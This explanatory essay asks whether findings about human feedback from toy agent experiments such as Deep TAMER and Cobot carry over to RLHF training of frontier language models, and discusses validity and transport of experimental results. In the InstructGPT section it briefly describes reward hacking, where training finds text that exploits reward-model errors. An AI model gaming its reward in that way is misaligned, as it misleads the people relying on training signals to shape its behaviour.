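# How far findings about human feedback from toy tasks generalize to frontier AI systems

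## How people train simple agents and how they train large models

In machine learning, human feedback is information from a person about how well a program is behaving, which the training process uses to change that behaviour. The person can press a button, give a rating on a scale or choose between two outputs. Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied human feedback with agents (programs that act in an environment and learn from what happens) that are simple enough to watch on a screen, such as a virtual dog, a game player or a small robot. This field is called interactive learning, or human-in-the-loop learning. Its experiments tend to involve at most a few dozen people and a toy task (a small, fully visible problem in which success is easy to see).

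Companies now use human feedback to train frontier systems, the most capable general AI models of their time. Annotators, people paid to judge or write a model's outputs, compare answers to questions on almost any subject. Older experiments with simple agents produced many findings about how people teach, including when they praise, what they overlook, and how they adjust as a learner improves. Whether those findings hold for annotators depends partly on how similar the two situations are.

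### A session with a simple agent

The training sessions in *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) were fairly typical of studies in which people train simple agents. Nine people each trained an agent to play the Atari video game Bowling. Each trainer first played two games alone, which taught them the rules and gave the experimenters a score to compare against. The trainer then practiced giving feedback for ten minutes, with an experimenter available to answer questions. Finally, the experimenter reset the agent and the trainer taught it from scratch for 15 minutes.

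About 20 times a second, the agent received the two latest screen images and made one of four moves: do nothing, up, down, or bowl. From time to time, the trainer sent a number rating how good or bad the play looked. The software used these numbers to estimate the feedback $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that this trainer would give to move $a$ in situation $s$, and the agent always made the move with the highest estimate. The software updated the estimate immediately after each new signal. It also learned again from stored signals every ten time steps, because people press buttons much more slowly than a neural network can learn. Trainers gave about one signal every 25 steps, or roughly 1,000 per session.

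People react late, so it is hard to tell which moves a signal refers to. The software therefore spread each signal over the moves of roughly the preceding four seconds, about 75 frames of play. Earlier work on TAMER, the method that Deep TAMER extends, had suggested concentrating the spread on more recent moves. That did worse in Bowling, in a side comparison of eight trainers with the original nine. Warnell and colleagues attributed this to trainers waiting to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the relevant throw. The comparison is very small, but it suggests that an estimate of how late people respond may not carry over even from one toy task to another.

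All nine trainers produced an agent that could play, and six of the agents outscored their trainers. The average agent overtook the average trainer after seven minutes, while two standard learning algorithms without a human teacher learned nothing useful in the full 15 minutes. The experiment covered only one game because, according to Warnell and colleagues, human training data is hard to obtain in quantity. The same constraint is probably a large part of why studies in this field tend to use small samples.

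### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The terms used to describe training for both simple agents and large models come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. A virtual dog in a corridor can illustrate these terms, which are defined here following *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021). The corridor is a row of five squares, with a crumb on the first and a full bowl on the fifth. The dog starts on the second.

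The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the square the dog stands on. An *action* is something it can do there: step left or step right. The *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, for example "always step right". The *reward* is the number that arrives after each action. Let it be 3 for reaching the crumb, 10 for reaching the bowl and 0 otherwise, and let either meal end the episode. The *return* is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

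$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Stepping left to the crumb earns a reward of 3 immediately, while walking right to the bowl earns 0, then 0, then 10. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from walking right is $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, so the best policy is to go right. With $\gamma = 0.5$, that return is only 2.5, so stepping left is better. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

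The reward can come from a person pressing a button instead of from food. The trainer can press "good" as soon as the dog takes its first step towards the bowl, two steps before it can eat. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ can learn the right route from such presses because each one already reflects the trainer's view of where the step leads. Deep TAMER depends on this, since its agent picks the move with the best predicted feedback and looks no further ahead. This kind of signal, which rates a behaviour without showing what to do instead, is called evaluative feedback.

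### RLHF for a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same terms to text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the usual mapping: the prompt is the state, the complete response is the action, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response. Most RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate episode that ends after one response, so there is only one reward and no need for a discount factor.

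InstructGPT is the standard example of training a large model with human feedback. OpenAI built it from GPT-3, a language model that had learned to continue text from the internet but often ignored what users asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. The contractors worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

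Annotators first wrote good answers themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts, which produced a starting model that followed instructions passably. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine model-written answers from best to worst. Each ranking gave from six pairwise comparisons, for four answers, to 36, for nine.

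From those pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Turning choices into scores requires a preference model, an assumption about how a person's liking for two options translates into the chance of picking one of them. RLHF generally uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

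$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted chance that A wins is $7.39 / 10.11$, or about 73%. A gap of 3 would raise it to 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give 73% again because only the gap matters, so you can't tell from a score alone whether an answer is good or bad. The slider in a toy experiment, by contrast, has a zero point that means something to the person who moves it.

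Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. If the annotator picks B, training narrows or reverses the gap between the two scores.

Any two annotators who supplied training data chose the same answer only 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices about as well, with 72.4% accuracy. When Ouyang and colleagues held back a fifth of the annotators from training and then predicted that group's choices, accuracy fell slightly, to 69.6%. This suggests that the model did not overfit much to individual annotators, but everyone in the test belonged to the same screened team.

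The last stage used about 31,000 further prompts and no human labels. When an agent has only four moves, a computer can score them all and pick the best, but nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt, so training has to search. The language model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This search may find text that scores well only because of an error in the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking. A Bowling trainer who sees the agent exploit a wrong estimate can press "bad" within seconds, but nobody is watching during this stage of RLHF.

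The usual protection is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model it began as, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Take $\beta = 0.1$. A plain answer with a score of 2.0 that has become 20 times as likely as it was pays $0.1 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.3$ and counts as 1.7. A strange answer with a score of 2.5 that has become 20,000 times as likely pays about 1.0 and counts as 1.5, so the plain one wins. The penalty limits how far the search can go, though it does nothing to correct the reward model's mistakes.

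Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Under the penalised objective, the gap between two answers' rewards equals $\beta$ times the gap between their log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$, so developers can use the scaled log-ratios in place of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. People still compare answers as before.

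Annotators preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results are harder to interpret because the annotators had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted. Their instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first when they labelled training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the final models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the annotators and the researchers.

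### From a chat-room character to InstructGPT

About two decades of work connect the two settings. In a 2001 study, Cobot, a character in an online text world, learned from its users' rewards and punishments. In the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, 18 participants used a slider to teach a virtual cook to bake a cake. TAMER (2009) learned to predict the trainer's feedback, while COACH (2017) treated feedback as a judgement of the agent's current policy. That year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Others then applied that method to summarising text, and Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as the same method applied to a much broader range of language tasks.

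Cobot came first in this line of work and looks least like a toy task. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe releasing the agent into LambdaMOO, a text world whose regulars had known one another for years. Every few minutes it chose among nine actions, such as staying silent, raising a topic, introducing two strangers or starting a "roll call", a local word game. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it, and ordinary gestures like a hug or a spank also counted a little. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions.

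Most of the feedback came from a few people. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one gave it 594 times. Isbell and colleagues had expected this, so they kept a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. Cobot learned to start a roll call with probability 0.99 for the user who gave the most feedback, but for the great majority it learned so little that its choices stayed close to random.

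Yet the average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Users may have tired of tricks they had once enjoyed, and those whose tastes Cobot had learned may have seen no need to keep rewarding it. The evidence for the second explanation comes from two dedicated trainers, who gave less feedback as Cobot's behavior came to suit them. The researchers also warn that nobody could repeat the experiment, because the population was a live community.

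Cobot's difficulties were much like those of a public chatbot. Its users disagreed, most of them gave little feedback, and no score showed whether a remark was good. InstructGPT handled disagreement in the opposite way, by pooling all annotators' judgments into one reward model. Research has not moved steadily from simple settings to complicated ones, since many experiments after Cobot, including Deep TAMER, used less messy tasks in which progress was easy to measure.

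### What people still do in frontier training

By 2026, comparisons from annotators are one of several training signals. The largest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the model's answer, for instance against a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that this method works mostly in mathematics and programming, where such checks are possible. *RubricHub* (2026) points out that software cannot check answers this way when a task has no clear right answer.

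Rubrics are the current attempt to fill that gap. A rubric is a list of criteria with weights, and an AI model judges whether an answer meets each one. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains a model to comment on student essays, gives the reward as a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. Say a comment should name a specific weakness (weight 3), suggest a remedy (weight 2) and be courteous (weight 1). A comment that does the first and last but not the second earns $4/6$, or 0.67. The method reaches tasks that no simple check covers, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that it leans heavily on the quality of the judge. AI models can also stand in for annotators more directly, by choosing between two answers.

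People still help train large models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that paid workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Anthropic repeats the statement for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 Anthropic adds that the training mix may include feedback from users. Google (2026) lists human-preference data in its July summary for Gemini, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. OpenAI has moved partly toward supervision by models. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company describes Astra as its first model for which other models had a significant part in supervising the training.

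It is harder to establish how much each signal contributes. Anthropic's two-sentence passage on its workers doesn't say how many there were or how many judgments they made. The scale of the training suggests that people can judge only a small fraction of it. Anthropic had AI models summarise roughly 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of reinforcement learning, across thousands of training environments, to look for misbehaviour in Claude Opus 5. A person reading one episode a minute, forty hours a week, would need about twelve years to get through them. People probably now make some of their contribution earlier, by writing down what they want and leaving a model to judge individual cases. Anthropic's training, for example, aims at the values in a written "constitution".

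This division of labour complicates applying findings from toy tasks to frontier systems. A program could check the outcome of a toy task, such as whether the dog reached the bowl. The closest equivalents in frontier training are mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests, which automatic checks can now judge. Human judgment is needed most for work whose success can't be directly observed, which is the work that toy experiments resemble least.

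The learners also differ in what they can do before feedback begins. Deep TAMER's agent had only been briefly trained to compress game images, so its trainer had to teach it to bowl from scratch. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) finds that reinforcement learning on a language model succeeds only if the model already gives the desired behaviour a reasonable probability. The paper studies automatic rewards in a simplified setting, so the result may not apply unchanged to human feedback. If it does, an annotator mostly selects among things the model can already do instead of teaching it new ones.

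On nearly every point that might affect how people teach, the settings are far apart:

| | Deep TAMER (2017) | InstructGPT (2022) | Frontier models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives feedback | Nine trainers, each with their own agent | About 40 screened contractors, pooled into one reward model | Paid workers and some users, beside AI judges and automatic checks |
| On what | The last few seconds of play in one game, with four possible moves | Whole written answers, four to nine per prompt, on many subjects | Choices between outputs and safety tests for people; answers with a known solution for software |
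| How often | Around 1,000 signals in 15 minutes, each with an immediate effect | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts, mostly before reinforcement learning begins | Automatic or AI-judged rewards across millions of episodes; people see a small fraction |
| Is success visible? | Yes: the pins fall and the score rises | Partly: the annotator can read the answer but must guess the user's intention | Yes to software in much of mathematics and code; elsewhere a matter of judgment |
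| How capable is the learner? | A beginner that overtakes its average trainer in seven minutes | A fluent writer that often ignores instructions | A model that already does professional programming and other expert work |

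## What it takes for an experimental result to generalize

A difference between a Bowling trainer and an annotator matters only if it changes the effect in question, so a long list of differences doesn't settle whether a finding about one applies to the other. Mice differ from people in almost every visible respect, yet medical researchers still learn a great deal from them. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers of science have spent decades studying how to tell which differences matter, mostly without AI in mind.

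### Kinds of validity

The same data can support one conclusion well and another badly, so validity is a property of each conclusion rather than of the experiment. The standard classification of validity comes from a 2002 textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of recommendations for experiments on how access to AI affects people's work, uses this classification and adds examples from AI research.

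Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the treatment caused the observed difference. If employees who choose to use an AI tool work faster than their colleagues, they may have been faster to begin with. Randomly assigning the tool removes that explanation, but others can arise, for instance if people in the comparison group secretly use AI.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure or task captures what it is named after. The guidelines give the example of a study that claims to measure writing quality but only counts words or scores grammar. The label "human feedback" can mislead in a similar way. In Deep TAMER it meant a number sent during play, and in InstructGPT it mostly meant a ranking of finished answers, so a finding about one may not concern the same activity as the other.

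External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks, measures and settings other than those studied. People often confuse it with ecological validity, which *Ecological Validity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines as the degree to which a research context reflects real-world environments. The context includes the physical setting, the information participants receive and the responses they make. A study that observes children's aggression during free play in a school yard has more ecological validity than one that measures aggression in a laboratory.

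A realistic setting is neither necessary nor sufficient for a result to generalize. Cobot worked for months in a real online community, but its results depended heavily on a few regulars, and another community might have produced quite different ones. In a 1968 experiment by Dallett and Wilcox, volunteers studied word lists with their heads inside an oddly shaped box full of flashing coloured lights. They recalled the words best when the conditions at recall matched those at study. People don't normally learn this way outside a laboratory, yet Godden and Baddeley found the same pattern in 1975 with scuba divers, who recalled words learned under water better under water than on land.

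### Repeating a result and extending it

Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result recurs. To replicate Deep TAMER, researchers would recruit new trainers and give them the same game, the same software and 15 minutes to train the agent. Many published findings fail to replicate, but even a successful replication of Deep TAMER would tell us little about the annotators who work on frontier systems. Generalization involves deliberately changing the study's conditions, or applying its result where conditions already differ.

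According to Shadish, Cook and Campbell, an experiment can differ from the case it is applied to in its people, treatments, outcomes or settings. A later version of this framework, from political science, gives a condition for each of the four that must hold before researchers can ignore the difference.

For an experimental result to generalize to other people, they must respond to the treatment much as the participants did, once researchers have accounted for the traits they measured. The version of the treatment used in the experiment must also have the same average effect as the version of interest, and the treatment must affect the recorded outcome in the same way as the outcome that matters. For instance, an annotator's approval of an answer is only a proxy for whether the answer helped the person who asked.

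Generalizing across settings is harder than across people because a typical experiment takes place in only one setting. Researchers have to identify which features of the setting affect the result and assume that no others do. Random assignment can't make this assumption true. Whether a question is about people or settings depends on whether the relevant feature varied within the experiment. An experiment with both novice and expert trainers provides evidence about both, but if every learner was a beginner, as in Deep TAMER, reanalyzing the data can't show how people teach an advanced one.

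The setting of an experiment also includes when it was run. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that findings lose their value faster when the objects of study change quickly, and uses the term "temporal validity" for a result's ability to hold at a later date. Munger was writing about the internet and politics, but the problem is at least as serious for AI research, where a new model can replace the one in the experiment before the paper comes out.

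### The transfer argument

Anyone who applies a laboratory finding somewhere new relies on an argument with four premises, usually without stating them:

1. The effect is real: it was not an accident of sampling or a flaw in the study.
2. Its cause is known, and correctly described.
3. That cause is present in the new setting.
4. Nothing in the new setting cancels or reverses it.

If all four premises are true, the effect should appear in the new setting and in the same direction. Its size may still differ, because the cause may be weaker there or act on fewer people. Internal validity and adequate statistics support the first premise. The second depends largely on construct validity, since a researcher who has mislabelled the treatment will look for the wrong thing in the new setting. The last two concern external validity, and an experiment run only in the original setting can't establish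 them by itself.

Whether the delay of a few seconds in the Bowling trainers' feedback would appear in other tasks depends on its cause. If the trainers were waiting for the pins to fall, as Warnell and colleagues thought, the same delay shouldn't appear in a game where each move shows its result at once. If they were merely slow to react, it should appear in almost any live task. The evidence that the delay matters for training is itself shaky, because it comes from comparing eight trainers with the nine in the main Deep TAMER experiment.

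In either case, the delay has no direct counterpart in InstructGPT, whose annotators ranked finished answers rather than a stream of moves that a signal could fall behind, so the third premise fails. It might hold if the cause is described more broadly, as a preference for withholding judgement until an outcome is visible. That preference could well apply to annotators, but an annotator who never learns how the user fared must judge anyway, so the fourth premise is in doubt. The broader description also needs evidence from more than one bowling game. Researchers face this trade-off whenever they try to make a narrow finding apply elsewhere by restating it more generally.

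In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature mainly lists threats to generalization and rarely states the assumptions that would justify it. They say this is partly because naming a threat makes a researcher look prudent while naming an assumption invites criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Writing out the four premises is a way to make such assumptions public.

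Checking the premises can seem to make the original experiment unnecessary. To know that the cause is present in the new setting and that nothing cancels it, one apparently has to study that setting in detail, and someone who has done that already knows whether the effect occurs there. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

Steel's solution is that researchers rarely need to compare everything. They can learn how a cause works in the system they can study, then compare the two systems only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Late steps are especially useful to compare, because an earlier difference that affects the outcome should usually show up there. Suppose a toy experiment shows that tired trainers become more lenient and that the agent then learns bad habits. A company can check whether this threatens its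 language model by seeing whether its annotators' ratings rise over a shift, without training a model on tired people's judgements. If ratings don't rise, there is little reason to worry about the later steps. If they do, the company still has to find out how the change affects the reward model.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell list five principles that people use, knowingly or not, when they generalize. The simplest is surface similarity. Screened contractors at one company, for example, probably behave like screened contractors at another. Researchers can also rule out irrelevant differences, for example by showing that students and retired people train an agent equally well. They can also identify the differences that do matter, which shows where a result stops holding. Interpolation and extrapolation use a pattern across tested values to estimate untested ones. An effect that holds in both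 five-minute and hour-long sessions probably holds at twenty minutes, but a forecast for a month of work is far riskier. Finally, causal explanation identifies which part of a treatment produces the effect and by what steps.

Surface similarity is little help in judging whether findings from toy tasks generalize, as the comparison of Deep TAMER with later systems showed. Interpolation is usually impossible too, because frontier systems lie well outside the range the early experiments tested. The remaining options are evidence about which differences matter and evidence about why the effect happens.

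### When reweighting is enough

In one common case, arithmetic can do much of the work. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works the same way at each age in both cities, the answer is to take the results for each age group from Los Angeles and the share of each age group from New York:

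$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ the trait that differs, such as age. The asterisk marks the new population. The expression $do(x)$ means that researchers set the treatment themselves, as in an experiment, instead of observing who happened to receive it. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula. When the treatment doesn't alter $z$, the same weights apply to the difference between treated and untreated people. Writing $\Delta(z)$ for the effect in group $z$, the effect in the new population is

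$$\Delta^* = \sum_z \Delta(z)\, P^*(z).$$

Suppose that a new screen layout makes people better at picking the more accurate of two answers. On some common scale the effect is 0.6 for novices and 0.1 for experts, who were already good at it. The researchers recruit volunteers, 80% of whom are novices, and find an average effect of

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.50.$$

A company then introduces the layout to a workforce in which only 20% are novices. The average effect there is

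$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.20.$$

The company gets an effect of 0.20, less than half the 0.50 found in the experiment, although the layout works exactly as before for each kind of person. Someone who knew only the 0.50 might conclude that the finding had failed to replicate, but someone who knew the two separate effects could have predicted the 0.20. The 2026 guidelines warn about this pattern, using the example of AI assistance that helps novices a lot and experts not at all.

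The calculation works only if it uses the right trait. Suppose the researchers recorded who had a university degree but not who was an expert. Two-fifths of the volunteers had a degree, and half of those were experts, while nobody without a degree was. The effect among graduates is then 0.35, midway between 0.6 for non-experts and 0.1 for experts. Now suppose the company hires only graduates and chooses them for their subject, so that 90% are experts. Reweighting by degree predicts an effect of 0.35, but the true effect is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.15$. The prediction is wrong because a degree was only a proxy for expertise, and a larger share of graduates were experts at the company than among the volunteers.

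Adjusting for a proxy can also introduce an error. In Pearl and Bareinboim's version, the researchers record language skills instead of age. If New York and Los Angeles have the same age distribution but New Yorkers acquire those skills earlier, the original result applies unchanged, and reweighting by language skill would make it wrong. The researchers can't distinguish this from a case where the cities differ in age using the recorded data alone; they also need to know how the differences arose.

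Another complication is that the treatment may change $z$. For example, the layout might work partly by getting people to read both answers to the end. Suppose that, with the new layout, people who read to the end choose correctly 90% of the time and people who skim choose correctly 60% of the time. Suppose also that 20% of the company's workers read to the end now, and that 70% would with the new layout. The correct prediction uses the 70% share and gives an accuracy of $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.81$, or 81%. Using the current share would give 66%. The company's current records don't show what the share would be under the new layout, so the company needs a small trial or further assumptions to estimate it.

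Reweighting the results doesn't help when the new setting includes conditions that the experiment never sampled. Suppose 20% of the company's judgements come from novices and 50% from experts on familiar material, while the other 30% concern answers so technical that nobody on the staff can fully follow them. The known parts contribute $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.17$. The rest contributes $0.3e$, where $e$ is the layout's effect on judgements of the technical answers, and the experiment provides no information about $e$. If $e$ could lie anywhere between $-0.6$ and $0.6$, the overall effect could lie anywhere between $-0.01$ and $0.35$, so even its sign is uncertain. A larger experiment of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range.

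This is the usual situation for findings from toy tasks. Much of the frontier work that needs human judgement is of a kind the early experiments didn't include at all, so it isn't just a different mix of the same tasks.

Pearl and Bareinboim handle such cases with diagrams of cause and effect in which researchers mark each mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Researchers assume that any unmarked mechanism works the same way in both, so marking none amounts to claiming that the settings are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. If they mark every mechanism, they have no grounds for transferring anything. Researchers have to decide for themselves where the marks belong, but they can then use the method to determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect.

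### How often laboratory results hold up

Because the premises are so hard to verify, it is useful to know how often such transfers have worked in the past. The best record comes from psychology. In 1999 Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman collected 38 pairs of average effects from 21 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies on one question. Each pair measured the same relationship in laboratory studies and in field studies. The laboratory and field effects had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Anderson and his colleagues concluded that psychology laboratories had been finding truths rather than trivialities.

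Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost the same, at 0.71 once Mitchell had left out one extreme pair. The breakdown by field was less reassuring:

| | Correlation between lab and field | Effects that changed direction |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.71 | 30 of 215 (14%) |
| Industrial and organizational psychology | 0.89 | 2 of 71 (3%) |
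| Social psychology | 0.53 | 21 of 80 (26%) |

Excluding industrial and organizational psychology, which studies people at work, lowers the overall figure to 0.55. About 23% of small effects reversed direction in the field, compared with 6% of medium effects and under 3% of large ones. Some of this difference is to be expected because, as Fradera (2012) points out in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, a small effect doesn't have to change as much to cross zero.

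A high correlation also doesn't show whether the effects are equally large. If every effect in the field were half its laboratory size, the correlation would still be 1. In Mitchell's data, the average difference between laboratory and field effects was only 0.01, but the individual differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, slightly larger than the average effect of 0.17. For any single topic, then, the change from laboratory to field was often as large as the effect being generalized.

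The figure of 0.89 may be too high for annotators, even though they are people at work. Mitchell found that laboratory studies of performance evaluation, in which people rate how well someone has done a job, predicted field results less well than studies of other topics in the same discipline. Those studies are probably the closest that this literature comes to RLHF. Discipline was also an unreliable guide to how well leadership research generalized. Leadership studies by organizational psychologists had a correlation of 0.63, against 0.93 for those by social psychologists, though these figures come from only 10 and 7 pairs of results respectively.

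Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reviewed more recent social science and again found 0.73, this time for the agreement between the rank orders of lab and field results. They caution that the haphazard way researchers make such comparisons may distort the figure. Selection is a problem for all these estimates. A comparison of meta-analyses can include a topic only after many people have studied it in both settings, which favours lines of research that were already going well.

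I expect a lower success rate for interactive learning for two more reasons. Averaging over many studies reduces the effect of each study's quirks, whereas a typical finding about training agents rests on one or two experiments. The psychologists also mostly compared the same type of activity in different settings, while going from a Bowling agent to a frontier model changes the task, the learner and the form of the feedback. I would treat 0.7 as an optimistic starting point.

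### What artificial experiments are for

*Unjustified generalization* describes generalizing from laboratory studies to the real-life situations that inspired them as a threat to validity so common that it can be hard to notice. In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook gave the classic reply to this sort of criticism, which is that researchers often don't intend to generalize this way. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen, even if it rarely does. When researchers do want to generalize, Mook adds, an artificial setting can strengthen their case.

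In some toy tasks, people can see everything the agent does. If they misjudge it there, they will probably also misjudge an agent whose work is mostly hidden, provided that seeing more generally helps. Accurate judgement in a fully visible game is much weaker evidence that people will judge accurately when most of the work is hidden.

Economists have had a similar dispute. Many now favour natural field experiments, in which people go about their daily activities without knowing they are being studied. List (2026) argues in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* that enthusiasm for this method should not count against lab experiments.

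Whether a toy experiment is good enough therefore depends on the kind of claim that someone wants to take from it. Four kinds are worth keeping apart:

| Claim | Example | What must hold in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: something can happen | A person can train an agent that outscores its trainer | The conditions that produced it can occur there |
| Direction: which way an effect goes | The new layout improves judgement | The effects that point the other way don't outweigh the rest |
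| Size: how large an effect is | The new layout improves judgement by 0.50 | The effect in each group and the share of each group are known, and the treatment and measure are equivalent |
| Ranking: which method works better | Spreading feedback evenly beats concentrating it on recent moves | The gap between the two methods keeps its sign |

Existence claims need the least support, because one sound case can refute a general statement that something is impossible, without having to transfer to another setting. Six of the nine Deep TAMER agents outscored their trainers, so it is false that an agent can never surpass the person who teaches it. To claim that the same can happen with a frontier model, we also need some reason to think that the relevant conditions can arise there. The Deep TAMER result does not show how often they do.

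A claim about the direction of an effect holds for any mix of people if the effect has the same sign in every group. If the sign differs between groups, the claim can fail when the mix changes. Suppose the layout distracts experts and has an effect of $-0.1$ on them, while novices still gain 0.6. The average effect is positive if novices make up more than one-seventh of the workforce and negative if they make up less. Researchers whose sample was 80% novices would miss this unless they analyzed the groups separately. Many theories predict only the direction of an effect, so political scientists now study agreement in sign as a question in its own right, as in Slough and Tyson (2025), *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*.

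To generalize a claim about the size of an effect, we need every quantity in the transport formula, and the treatment and outcome must match those of the experiment. Few findings from toy tasks come close to meeting these requirements. For example, the figure of one signal every 25 steps comes from nine people playing one game with one piece of software, and it has no obvious counterpart in RLHF.

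The ranking of two methods can reverse from one group of people to another even when both methods work for everybody, although a ranking depends only on the sign of the difference between their effects, not its size. Suppose method A has an effect of 0.6 on novices and 0.1 on experts, while method B has effects of 0.4 and 0.3. Among the volunteers, 80% of whom are novices, A has the larger average effect, 0.50 to 0.38. In the company, where 20% are novices, B has the larger average effect, 0.32 to 0.20. The methods tie when novices are half the group. A similar reversal may explain why the preferred way of assigning delayed feedback changed between the earlier TAMER experiments and Bowling, another toy task. Papers that introduce a training method nearly always make a ranking claim, so this weakness affects much of the literature on interactive learning.

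### The 2026 guidelines for trials with AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and then measure their performance. It organizes them around the four kinds of validity in the 2002 textbook (internal, construct, external and statistical) and a fifth principle of transparency and repeatability. Studies of human feedback usually measure how well the agent learned, so the guidelines don't fit them exactly, but most of the reasoning still applies.

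The most useful part of the guidelines is a template for stating results. A researcher should be able to name the population and task, what the trial assigned, the estimated change with its margin of error, the comparison condition and the study period, and then say where the claim would need more evidence. For the layout example, the statement would read roughly like this: among volunteers, 80% of whom were novices, a one-hour session with the new layout improved choices between pairs of short answers by 0.50 compared with the old layout, and any claim about experts, longer answers or later models needs further evidence. The guidelines treat difficulty in filling in the template as a sign that the researcher is claiming too much.

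Other recommendations bear on particular premises of the transfer argument. To establish that an effect is real, the guidelines call for a p-value below 0.005 before researchers announce a new causal effect, where most fields accept 0.05. A p-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. To identify the cause, researchers should write down in advance how they think the treatment works and how it might fail, and collect interviews or recordings that could show whether they were right. For generalization, they should define the target population, measure participants' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to conditions, and plan which groups to compare. The guidelines also identify short artificial tasks and changes of model version as common reasons why results don't extend to real use.

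Nobody has yet tested whether following these recommendations produces better research, as the guidelines acknowledge. The recommendations are also demanding. A study the size of Deep TAMER could meet the disclosure requirements but would very likely be too small to estimate separate effects for several groups.

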